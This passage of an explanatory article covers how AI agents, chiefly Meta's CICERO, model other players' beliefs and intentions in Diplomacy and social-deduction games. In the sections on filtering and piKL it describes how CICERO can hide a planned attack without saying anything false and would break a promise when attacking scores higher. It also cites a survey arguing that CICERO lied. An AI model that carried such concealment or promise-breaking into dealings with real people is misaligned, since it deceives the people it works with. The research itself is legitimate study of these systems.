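# Modeling other players' beliefs and intentions in negotiation and social-deduction games

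## What do Diplomacy and hidden-role games demand of a player?

People play Diplomacy, Werewolf, Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower largely by talking. Success depends on working out what the other players believe and intend, and on winning their trust, sometimes to mislead them. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from these. Researchers use these games to test whether AI agents have a working version of that ability. In 2022 Meta entered an agent named CICERO in an online Diplomacy league against people, and by late 2026 the newest commercial language models were playing Blood on the Clocktower against one another. How much we can learn about a player from a win depends on the rules of the game.

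### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and fight over a map on which 34 provinces count as supply centers. A power may keep only one army or fleet for each center it holds. Whoever reaches 18 centers wins, though the surviving players can agree to a draw. Players draw lots for their countries, which is the only element of chance according to Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy rules* (2008).

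Every unit has the same strength and a province holds only one unit, so a unit cannot dislodge another on its own. A second unit has to give up its own move to add its strength to the attack, which is called support. *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) gives the example of an army in Brest that moves on Picardy with support from a fleet in the English Channel. The attack has a strength of two and dislodges an unsupported defender. The two units can belong to different players. If France owns the army and England the fleet, the attack depends on an English order that France cannot see. Even if England orders the support it promised, an enemy fleet can cut that support by attacking the Channel from the North Sea, which leaves the army with a strength of one.

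Diplomacy players negotiate, usually privately in pairs, for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may promise anything, and no promise is binding. Each player then writes orders in secret, and everyone reveals them at the same time. In one example from the Wizards of the Coast rules, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Because the Russian army is still in Prussia, neither can move.

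A Diplomacy player has to trust someone, because a player without allies faces attacks from several sides. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CICERO, describes the difficulty as building trust in a setting that encourages players to trust nobody. An agent has to allow for partners who break their word and partners who doubt the agent's. Calhamer advised players to imagine running the other country and consider which offers from their own country they would welcome. He thought overly hard bargains were pointless because the other side would not keep them. He preferred agreements that enforce themselves. For example, Germany and Russia might agree to stay out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea, which have no supply centers. A player who breaks that agreement captures no supply center on the first move, so the victim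 has time to respond.

Some Diplomacy positions require players to predict each other's moves even if nobody speaks. Calhamer describes one in which Italy holds Naples and Tunis and has one fleet nearby, and a Turkish fleet can reach either port. If both fleets head for the same port, they block each other and Italy keeps everything. If they head for different ports, Turkey takes one. Italy therefore tries to guess where Turkey will go, and Turkey tries to guess what Italy expects. An Italian player who flips a coin can't be outguessed, but loses a port half the time. A player who notices that this opponent always goes for Naples can do better, at least until the opponent realizes this and adapts.

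### Werewolf, Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower

In a hidden-role game, or social-deduction game, a minority of players secretly belong to an opposing team, and the majority must identify them through discussion and votes. The minority know who their teammates are, while the other players usually know only their own roles.

Werewolf, also called Mafia, dates from 1986. Brand (2026) describes a common version in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*. During the day, the surviving players argue until a majority agrees on someone to execute, and everyone then learns that player's team. At night, the wolves secretly choose a victim. The village wins when no wolves remain, and the wolves win once the villagers no longer form a majority.

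Most versions add special roles. A detective, or seer, learns one player's allegiance each night. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-player game with three wolves, three plain villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter. The witch sees whom the wolves have attacked and may save that player, or poison another. The hunter may shoot someone on dying. These roles bring real information into the game, but the players who hold them cannot use it freely. As Andrew Plotkin points out in *Mind Mind Game Game* (1998), a seer cannot prove her claim, and the wolves will probably kill her if they suspect what she is. She has to make her true accusations without drawing attention to herself, just as the wolves do with their false ones.

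*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes Avalon as a game of up to five missions, during which no player is eliminated. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes openly on it. The members of an approved team then secretly choose to pass or fail the mission, and one fail vote is usually enough to make it fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin, an evil player, gets one guess at the identity of Merlin, a good player who has known from the start who is evil. Evil wins if the guess is right, and good wins if it is wrong.

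Merlin therefore has to steer the others without appearing to know anything. The ordinary good players, or servants, often pretend to have secret knowledge so that the Assassin will suspect the wrong person. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) stresses that both sides have a reason to lie, so catching someone in a lie does not reveal which team they are on. Light and colleagues include a game in which one player used the votes to work out a list of suspects and a plan for the next team. The analysis was too good for a servant, and the Assassin promptly and correctly named that player as Merlin.

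Blood on the Clocktower is the most elaborate of these games. One evil player is the Demon, who kills at night. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins when only two players are left alive. An execution needs votes from at least half as many players as are alive. Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Rules Explanation* also covers several rules that Werewolf lacks. Players may talk privately as well as publicly. Dead players can still talk, and each has one vote left. Every player has a character, often with a special power. If a character is drunk or poisoned, its power does not work, and the neutral referee may give that player false information without saying so. An honest player can therefore spread falsehoods unknowingly, which the evil team can exploit. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes the evil team's task as telling a story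 that fits the information already circulating while corrupting the information still to come.

### Beliefs, intentions and cheap talk

In research on these games, a belief is usually a set of probabilities over things a player cannot see. For example, Light and colleagues built a simple rule-based Avalon player to compare with language models. It lists every possible combination of good and evil players, gives each the same probability, and removes any that the mission results rule out.

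Suppose a servant in a five-player game knows that two of the other four are evil. There are six possible evil pairs, and each player appears in three of them, so each has a 1/2 chance of being evil. Players 1 and 2 then go on a mission, and one fail turns up. This rules out the pair of players 3 and 4. Of the five pairs left, players 1 and 2 each appear in three and players 3 and 4 each appear in two, so their chances of being evil become 3/5 and 2/5. This calculation only counts the possible pairs and ignores what the players have said.

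An intention is what a player plans to do, such as Russia's plan to keep its army in Prussia. A first-order belief is about the world or someone's intention, such as Germany's belief that the army will leave. A second-order belief is about what another player believes, such as Russia's belief that Germany thinks the army will leave. Lying relies on second-order beliefs, because the liar chooses words by predicting what the listener will conclude from them. Much of Merlin's play also relies on them, because it depends on what the Assassin is likely to conclude from each remark.

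Most of what players say is cheap talk, meaning messages that anyone can send freely and that bind no one. Cheap talk can still be informative. If England and France would both gain from attacking Germany together, neither has much reason to mislead the other about where its units are going. Calhamer observed that negotiating players usually try to help both their countries at the expense of those outside the deal. He also warned Germany not to count on Russia merely because an agreement suited both, since Russia's player might be a fool. When players' interests are directly opposed, words alone provide very little information. A wolf can say "I am a villager" as easily as a villager can. A statement or action is evidence of a player's role only to the extent that wolves and villagers make it at different rates.

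### An inference, and how it fails

Take a game of Werewolf with seven players, two of them wolves. A villager knows her own role and nothing more, so each of the other six has a 2/6 chance of being a wolf, or 1/3. On the first day one of them, Tom, pushes to execute someone who then proves innocent. Suppose that wolves do this 60% of the time and villagers, through honest error, 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her

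$$P(\text{wolf}\mid\text{push})=\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.6}{\tfrac13\times 0.6+\tfrac23\times 0.3}=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.2}=\frac12.$$

Each of the two rates here must be the chance that a player pushes against a target and the target turns out to be innocent. If they were rates of pushing against a target already known to be innocent, she would first have to exclude that target. That would leave two wolves among five players, giving a starting chance of 2/5 and an answer of 4/7.

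Suppose the wolves know that villagers suspect anyone who led a mistaken execution, so they hold back and lead one only 30% of the time, exactly as often as villagers do. The same formula now gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), which is 1/3, so she learns nothing from Tom's behavior. If she keeps using the old 60%, she will put his chance of being a wolf at 1/2 when it is really 1/3, and she would have done better to ignore his behavior. If wolves led mistaken executions only 15% of the time, the chance that Tom is a wolf would be 1/5, and leading one would count in a player's favor. Once villagers realized this, wolves would have a reason to lead them more often again.

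So the figure she needs, how often wolves push, depends on what they expect her to conclude. If her model of the other players leaves out their model of her, she will misjudge the opponents who have thought hardest about her.

Villagers do not know who the wolves are, so they sometimes push to execute one. In a game with two wolves, a wolf who wanted to be indistinguishable from the villagers would sometimes have to push to execute its own partner, which would hurt its side.

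That problem disappears when there is one mafioso and one detective, and Brand has proved that the mafioso's best strategy is then to copy the villagers. The mafioso follows their procedure exactly by day and picks a victim at random by night. Any visible departure leads to immediate execution. Posing as the detective always loses with five or more players, and with four it wins half the time, compared with two thirds for copying. The proof assumes players have cryptographic tools, including anonymous messages and unforgeable signatures, which no group around a table has. So while it is good evidence for the logic of copying, we can't infer much from it about how people play. Real wolves, whether people or language models, may try to behave like villagers and fail, and social reading in these games relies mostly on such failures.

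### Three skills behind one win rate

Suppose our villager correctly works out that Tom is a wolf. She has done the social reading, which means inferring hidden roles, beliefs or intentions from what others say and do. But she has only one vote, so she needs social influence to get the rest of the village to vote with her. Social influence means changing what other players believe or do by talking to them. Players also have to choose good moves, such as which player a seer should check tonight or which province to attack, and this would matter even if nobody spoke.

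Researchers divide the necessary skills in slightly different ways. Bakhtin and colleagues distinguish reasoning about other players' beliefs, goals and intentions from persuading them and building relationships. Light and colleagues separate deduction from two forms of influence, persuading teammates and deceiving opponents. Under either division, an agent can be strong in one skill and weak in another. A Diplomacy player with excellent tactics may win without understanding the other players, and a villager may infer everyone's role correctly but lose because nobody listens to her.

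A win rate combines all of this with luck. Gao and colleagues note that a player can lose after a good decision because a teammate later blunders, or win after a bad one because an opponent makes a mistake. Their own experiment shows how hard it is to infer causes from results. They had language models play nine-player Werewolf with and without a running table of the probabilities of each player's role, using the same 200 random seeds in both conditions. The good side won 39% of games with the table and 20.5% without it.

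The good side's win rate nearly doubled, but the experiment cannot show whether the agents had become better at social reading or at any other skill. Their actions agreed with what the table suggested only about a fifth of the time. In other games, giving the table to the wolves alone helped the good side more than giving it to the good side alone, the reverse of what one would expect if the table simply made its holders better players. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open.

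### Why not chess or poker?

Many of the earlier landmarks in game-playing AI came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and talking to the opponent has no value. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that such games are easier for AI developers because an agent can learn to play them well without any knowledge of people. It can train by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself. In a balanced two-player game of this kind, certain training methods will, given enough computing power, arrive at a policy that no opponent can beat on average. (A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player may take in a situation.)

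Poker players bluff about their hidden cards, whereas Werewolf players, as Plotkin put it, bluff only about whether other players are bluffing. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which covers a set of public contests between AI models, treats chess as a test of reasoning, Werewolf as a test of social deduction and poker as a test of handling risk.

Self-play no longer guarantees strong play once a player needs cooperation from people. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a self-play agent with superhuman results in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several humans, even though those games allowed no messages. Its play did not fit what potential human allies expected. CICERO's planning therefore starts from predictions of how people would move.

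Werewolf and Avalon are harder to classify. Brand points out that Mafia is a two-player game in game-theoretic terms, because only teams win or lose. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019), which introduced an Avalon-playing program named DeepRole, instead presents hidden-role games as a step beyond two-player contests, toward alliances and friendships. I think both descriptions are valid. Two teams compete to win, but members of the larger team do not know who their teammates are, and they cannot act as one player until they work out whom to trust.

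These games appeal to experimenters because players can say whatever they like and the game still produces a definite winner. Patel spent about $20,000 on having AI models play Blood on the Clocktower because he knew of no other benchmark that clearly showed the abilities involved. His rankings are based on 386 games. Hidden-role games also leave a complete record of the conversation and reveal the roles at the end, so a researcher can compare what a player believed about the others at any point with the truth, which is rarely possible with everyday conversations.

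That answer key, however, lists only roles, not what anyone was thinking. Clay and colleagues admit that they struggled to label individual Avalon messages accurately as truthful or deceptive. In Diplomacy, the orders show whether players did what they said they would do, but not why. If Russia says its army will leave Prussia and then keeps it there, Russia has broken a commitment, whatever the reason. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a player's moves may not match an earlier message because the message was dishonest or because later messages changed the sender's plans.

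## How does CICERO predict and use other players' intentions?

CICERO uses each Diplomacy message as evidence about the orders players are about to write, and it writes its own messages to fit a move it has already planned. Meta AI's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022), describes four steps. CICERO first predicts what every player will do this turn, based on the board and its conversations so far. A planning algorithm refines those predictions and uses them to pick a move for CICERO and a move to discuss with the player it is talking to. A language model then writes several messages that fit those moves, and filters discard the bad ones. CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and when negotiating time runs out, it plays the last move it planned.

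The planner works only with moves, never with sentences. One model turns conversations into probabilities of moves, and another turns planned moves into messages.

### Why self-play fails with human allies

DORA was the self-play agent that did poorly with human allies. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained it to play no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, using no data from human games (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equally good players would each average about 14%, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that had learned from human games. One SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA.

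DORA could play well, but only with partners that shared its habits. Shared habits are essential in Diplomacy because a support order must match the supported move exactly. If France and England attack Germany together, they have to settle which of them moves and which supports. Either arrangement works as long as both players expect it, but an agent trained only with the opposite arrangement will support a move that its partner never makes. Even DORAs from separate training runs were bad partners for each other, and one copy playing with six from the other run scored only 3% to 8%.

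An agent trained only by self-play can learn conventions that people don't use. More computing power would not solve this problem, because nothing in self-play favors human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compare this to language, since agents that developed their own way of communicating from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They also ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people. DORA, which was trained by self-play without human data, had an average score of 13%. Diplodocus-High, which they trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human play, averaged 27%. CICERO's planner uses the same kind of penalty.

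### Labeling messages with intents

To teach CICERO how people play and talk, Bakhtin and colleagues obtained records of 125,261 human games from the website webDiplomacy. Dialogue was included in 40,408 of them, with 12.9 million messages in total. The researchers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict the next message a player would send. Its input included the player's conversations, the board, recent orders and the player's rating. During play, the researchers always set the rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate better players, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the technical appendix to the CICERO paper.

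Such a model writes what people tend to write in a given position, which may be unrelated to CICERO's plans. The researchers therefore made its messages depend on an intent, a set of planned actions for the speaker and the listener. They define a message's intent as the actions the two players would most likely take, this turn and over the next few, if neither said anything more. For example, if the intent has the speaker moving into Bulgaria with the listener's support, the model might write a request for that support.

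Training the model this way required an intent for every human message, but players had not recorded their intents. The orders they gave at the end of the turn were an unreliable substitute because they could differ from the plans in their messages, as with Russia's false promise to leave Prussia. If the researchers had labeled that promise with Russia's real order, the model would have learned to lie by writing "I'm leaving Prussia" when CICERO planned to stay.

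The researchers instead trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, using only a "truthful" subset of turns. For each turn, they had a dialogue model estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn," then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

Players also change their minds after sending a message, so when labeling a message, the researchers cut off the conversation at that point and added two invented messages, one from each player, saying "I've entered those orders." The labeling model then predicted what the players would do if they had just reached an agreement. In the Prussian example, it should predict that Russia leaves.

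Only the labeling model was trained on the "truthful" subset. The dialogue model's training data still included lies, labeled as if they were sincere. The dialogue model therefore learned to write messages that match the intent it receives, so CICERO's honesty about its current move depends mostly on whether that intent is its real plan.

Brown and colleagues checked the labels against 194 messages that they had matched with orders by hand. The simplest version of the labeling model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, the invented agreements to 93%, and the "truthful" subset to 97%. The test measured only whether a label fitted the words of a message, so it could not measure whether the sender meant them.

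### Choosing what to propose

During play, the planner supplies the intent. For its own part of the intent, CICERO uses the move it currently plans to make. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this rule to make CICERO as honest and as good at coordinating as possible. They note that the rule can reveal a planned attack. It can also produce odd messages, because people rarely announce hostile moves honestly, so the language model has few examples to imitate.

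For the listener's part, CICERO chooses from moves that the listener might plausibly make. According to Brown and colleagues, a move qualifies if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most likely move, both in the planner's prediction and in a model of what people tend to discuss at such moments. If the most likely move has a probability of 50%, a move at 5% still qualifies. CICERO then chooses the qualifying move with the highest expected score for itself.

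CICERO may therefore propose something that the listener was unlikely to do otherwise. Its prediction of the listener's moves sets the range of things it can ask for, so it uses the prediction to influence the listener as well as to anticipate them. This applies only to the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the intent for later turns.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how CICERO's messages change when its intent changes but the board stays the same. In their example, CICERO plays England. If its intent is to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, it asks France to support the landing. If its intent is to help France take Belgium, it offers France support.

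### Filtering the messages

The language model still makes mistakes, so CICERO rejects many of its messages. It uses sixteen classifiers to detect nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell human messages from faulty ones, such as copies with one province name swapped for another. In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. During the league games, they rejected 53% of the messages they checked.

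Another filter looks for messages that contradict CICERO's plan. It estimates how likely the planned move is, given the conversation with and without the new message, and rejects the message if it lowers that estimate too much. For example, if CICERO plans to hold Venice, a message saying it will leave Venice lowers the estimate. This filter caught 65% of contradictory messages and wrongly rejected 24% of the others. The 65% figure is imprecise because only 20 of the 1,013 test messages were contradictory.

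A message can pass both checks and still harm CICERO. An honest message about a planned attack, for example, gives the victim time to defend. CICERO therefore also scores messages by their effect on its expected value, meaning the final score it can expect on average. The language model writes eight candidates. For each one, CICERO adds the message to the conversation, predicts the listener's moves again, and works out how well its planned move would do against them. Leaving out the other five players, the score of a message $m$ is

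$$V(m)=\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(a_j\mid m)\,u_i(a_i^*,a_j),$$

where $a_i^*$ is CICERO's planned move, $\pi_j(a_j\mid m)$ is the probability that the listener plays $a_j$ after reading the message, and $u_i$ is CICERO's expected final score.

Suppose CICERO plans an attack with an expected score of 0.20 if the listener does not defend and 0.12 if the listener does. After a vague message, the listener defends 30% of the time, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.176. After a revealing message, the listener defends 60% of the time, and the expected score drops to 0.152.

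The filter acts only if the best and worst scores among the eight candidate messages differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1. It then discards the three lowest-scoring messages and picks at random from the other five. Brown and colleagues set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. They chose to remove the worst blunders rather than always send the highest-scoring message, which might have restricted the dialogue too much. Diplomacy experts compared accepted messages with rejected ones and, when they had a preference, chose the accepted message 62% of the time.

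This calculation doesn't include whether a message is true, so the filter can remove an honest message only because it reveals too much. CICERO can therefore conceal an attack without saying anything false. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, uses game transcripts to argue that CICERO also lied.

### How good were the messages?

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from CICERO's dialogue model and two simpler versions of it in 126 game situations. One simpler version received only the conversation, and the other also received the state of the game. The experts judged whether each message was consistent with the board, consistent with CICERO's plan, and notably better than an average person's message. The table also gives perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the messages people actually sent.

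| Model | Consistent with board | Consistent with plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With game state and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Information about the game mainly helped the model write messages that matched the board. Adding intents made only four more of the 126 messages match the board, but it made twelve more match the plan, which was the purpose of the intents. The experts were among the paper's authors and had selected situations they found interesting, but they did not know which model had written which message, so they could not easily have favored CICERO.

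Better messages did not produce better results in simulated games. Brown and colleagues put one CICERO in games with six agents that only imitated human players, and its average score was 32.0%. A version without intents or filters averaged 35.5%. The number of messages had a much greater effect. A version of CICERO that sent about four times as many scored 50.4%. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so any talkative player could exploit them. These games are therefore weak evidence on whether intents help with human partners.

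CICERO's results against people cannot settle this either, because its moves may have contributed more to them than its messages did. It finished in the top 10% of league players who played more than one game, and in the later games of *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) it held more supply centers on average than its human opponents.

### Predicting moves with piKL

CICERO's predictions start from a model that imitates human players. Given the board and a conversation, it estimates how likely each player is to choose each move. Used alone, this model is easy to manipulate. In an example from Brown and colleagues, it gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement,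 so the model had learned that they predict the move. If an agent chose its own moves this way, opponents could get it to make bad moves by thanking it for agreeing to them.

The planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by also considering what each player would gain. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it in work on chess, Go and no-press Diplomacy. It treats the imitation model's prediction as an anchor policy and assumes that each player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximize

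$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score when the others play $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for that departure.

If the others' play stays fixed, the best policy under this formula gives each move $a$ a probability of

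$$\pi_i(a)\propto\tau_i(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the player's expected score from that move. The algorithm multiplies each anchor probability by the exponential factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a player has promised not to attack CICERO. The anchor gives a probability of 0.8 to keeping the promise and 0.2 to attacking. Keeping it would give the player an expected score of 0.30, and attacking would give 0.36. The predicted chance of an attack is then

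$$P(\text{attack})=\frac{0.2\,e^{0.36/\lambda}}{0.8\,e^{0.30/\lambda}+0.2\,e^{0.36/\lambda}}=\frac{1}{1+4e^{-0.06/\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the probability of an attack is about 21%, close to the anchor. It rises to 31% with $\lambda=0.1$ and to 83% with $\lambda=0.02$. Adding $\lambda$ to the gain from attacking multiplies the odds of an attack by $e$, or about 2.7. With $\lambda=0.02$, the gain of 0.06 is three times $\lambda$, so the odds increase by a factor of about 20, from 1:4 to 5:1.

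Each player's best move depends on what the others are likely to do, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it applies the formula to every player, using its current prediction of the others' play, and averages the result with those of earlier rounds. The predictions settle into an equilibrium in which no player can improve $U_i$ by changing only their own policy.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 no-press games between people. With $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six imitation agents. DORA, the agent trained without human games, predicted only 29.1% of the orders correctly. Planning improved the prediction of human moves in chess and Go, but in Diplomacy it strengthened play without changing accuracy much, so the Diplomacy results do not show that piKL models human players better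 than imitation does.

No single $\lambda$ suits every player, since some stick closely to what they said and others take any good opportunity to attack. CICERO therefore draws $\lambda$ at random in each round from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. Bakhtin and colleagues, who developed this version for Diplodocus, suggest thinking of each value as a type of player. If the six values are equally likely, the predicted chance of an attack after the promise above is about 70%. CICERO also raises the values when the outcome is more uncertain, and multiplies them by ten on the first turn, when people choose a wide variety of openings.

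CICERO chooses its own move by maximizing $u_i+\lambda\log\tau_i$, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.003. If CICERO had made the promise in the example, the anchor would add only 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.004 of expected score, to the value of keeping it over attacking. Attacking gains 0.06, so CICERO would attack. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the conversation more weight in predicting other players' moves than in choosing CICERO's own, so that CICERO could depart from the move a person would probably make when that move was poor.

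The expected scores come from a separate model the researchers trained by self-play, using an anchor learned from human games to keep its play close to that of humans. The model receives the board and recent orders but no messages, because simulating conversations throughout millions of turns would have taken too much computation.

### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues use an example to show how a conversation changes CICERO's plan. CICERO plays France and is fighting England, though both would gain from stopping. It offers to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy.

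If CICERO is playing France and England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for a French withdrawal, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will retreat to the North Sea. It withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

If England replies that it cannot trust a player who has been fighting it all game, CICERO puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, keeps its armies on the coast, and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

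England may also try to exploit the offer by agreeing to leave only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects those moves because they would leave France too vulnerable. CICERO still withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place to defend the coast.

CICERO can reject England's excessive demand just by calculating that the suggested moves have a low expected score. It doesn't need to determine whether England is sincere. The authors picked this position to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often CICERO responds this sensibly in real games.

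### Keeping track of who has heard what

CICERO should not predict that a player will react to a private conversation they could not hear. Brown and colleagues give the example of Italy telling Austria that it will move to Venice. France does not know about this plan, so it cannot adapt to it. If CICERO used all its conversations to predict everyone's moves at once, its prediction for France could include a response to the secret plan.

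CICERO plans separately with each of the other six players. To predict Austria's moves, it builds one anchor policy for Austria and another for itself from the board, recent orders and its conversation with Austria. It then runs piKL between the two players. For the remaining five, it uses a policy from self-play that ignores messages. It repeats the process for France, using its conversation with France.

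This produces six separate predictions, but the other players also make private deals with one another. Germany may have promised to support France into either Munich or the Ruhr, and CICERO does not know which. If CICERO gave each player a 50% chance of choosing each province and treated their choices as independent, it would expect Germany to support a move France isn't making half the time, even though real allies would usually choose the same province.

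To correct this, CICERO draws 1,000 combinations of moves from its separate predictions and gives more weight to combinations whose moves tend to occur together. Each combination's weight is its probability in a model of all the players' joint moves, divided by the probability it would have in the same model if the players chose independently. Suppose the joint model gives a 50% chance to both players choosing Munich and a 50% chance to both choosing the Ruhr. If they chose independently, each of the four possible pairs would have a 25% chance, so each matching pair has a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2 and each mismatch has a weight of 0. The attack could still come at either place, but only coordinated attacks now carry any weight. CICERO chooses its own move against these weighted combinations.

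### What CICERO leaves out

CICERO never classifies a message as true or false. It can guard against a false promise only by predicting that the player would gain from breaking it, or that people rarely keep such promises in similar positions. CICERO could therefore act on a lie from a player with no obvious reason to betray it, especially if the lie resembles promises that people usually keep.

Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that CICERO reasons about dialogue only in terms of moves in the current turn. Its messages can mention later turns, but the planner does not compare different long-term agreements. An intent cannot represent a question, an explanation or a decision to share a secret. CICERO sometimes writes such messages, but the planner cannot directly trigger them.

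CICERO's most serious omission is probably that it does not model how its words affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Suppose it is considering breaking a promise to Austria by attacking. The model that estimates its future score can account for the orders, but not for the promise they break. CICERO therefore expects an attack on a trusting ally to hurt its score no more than the same attack on a player it had promised nothing. On the next turn, it may correctly predict retaliation from Austria's angry messages, but it could not consider that anger when it decided to attack.

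A human player might keep a minor promise now to ask for something important later. CICERO could keep the same promise because the move was good anyway or because people usually keep such promises, but it would not do so to earn Austria's trust.

### Beliefs or forecasts?

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to theory of mind. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Communications of the ACM* (2022), argue that CICERO succeeds without directly representing thoughts such as what France thinks another player is about to do. They suggest that human players do form such thoughts. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports the view that CICERO's approach is an elementary theory of mind, and quotes one of CICERO's researchers, who described the work as "understanding the beliefs, goals and intentions of the other players."

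CICERO clearly models other players' intentions, at least if an intention is a probability of making a certain move. The argument that it also models their beliefs is based mainly on how it plans separately with each player. Meta AI states that CICERO also predicts what other players think its own policy will be. When it plans with Austria, it predicts its own moves from the conversation Austria has seen, and it does the same for France. Its estimate of what Austria expects can therefore differ from its estimate of what France expects, and both can differ from what it finally does.

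This allows CICERO to predict some actions that result from false beliefs. If it tells Austria that it will move to Venice but then finds a better move, its prediction of Austria's response still depends on the conversation about Venice, because Austria has not heard about the change. The filter that scores messages by expected value relies on the same difference between what CICERO plans and what the listener knows. In that limited sense, CICERO has second-order beliefs about its own orders this turn.

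CICERO represents players' intended moves, but it has no comparable way to represent what Austria thinks of CICERO's character or what Austria believes Turkey has promised Russia. It also doesn't infer each player's goals. The same model estimates expected scores for all seven players, so CICERO can account for a player who cares more about revenge than winning only if the anchor policy, which imitates human play, predicts that player's moves. CICERO's researchers tested how well its planning algorithm, piKL, predicts moves, but they did not ask players what they believed and compare the answers with CICERO's estimates.

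Marcus and Davis are therefore right that CICERO does not represent beliefs as explicit thoughts. It predicts each player's moves from the board and from what that player has heard. This suits Diplomacy quite well, because another player's beliefs can affect CICERO only through the orders and messages they lead to.

In Werewolf, players vote based on their beliefs about who is a wolf, so they need to track suspicion directly. *MultiMind* (2025) describes an agent that estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player, including the agent itself, and chooses what to say partly to reduce the suspicion against it.

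## Does CICERO win by understanding people or by playing the board well?

CICERO scored about twice as much as its average opponent in an online league against people. Later experiments suggest that its moves contribute more to its success than its messages do. But choosing good moves in Diplomacy requires predicting what people will do, so an agent can be a mediocre negotiator and still win partly by understanding its opponents.

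### The league games

Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO in 40 league games on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so each took less than two hours. A player who reached 18 supply centers scored 100%. Otherwise the game stopped at the end of game year 1908, and the players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers each held. For example, if they finished with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the leader would hold 29% of the centers but score 100/238, or 42%.

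CICERO's average score was 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the six opponents share the rest. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The short turns probably helped CICERO. A person has five minutes to talk to six others, whereas CICERO ran each conversation on a separate machine and needed only 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, according to Brown and colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *On the Diplomacy AI*, argues that online players get along with those who will discuss plans in detail, which favors an agent that can do this with everyone at once. He expects CICERO to do worse against people who have more time. Bakhtin and colleagues also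 thought longer turns would be harder for it, because players then negotiate in more detail.

### Passing as human

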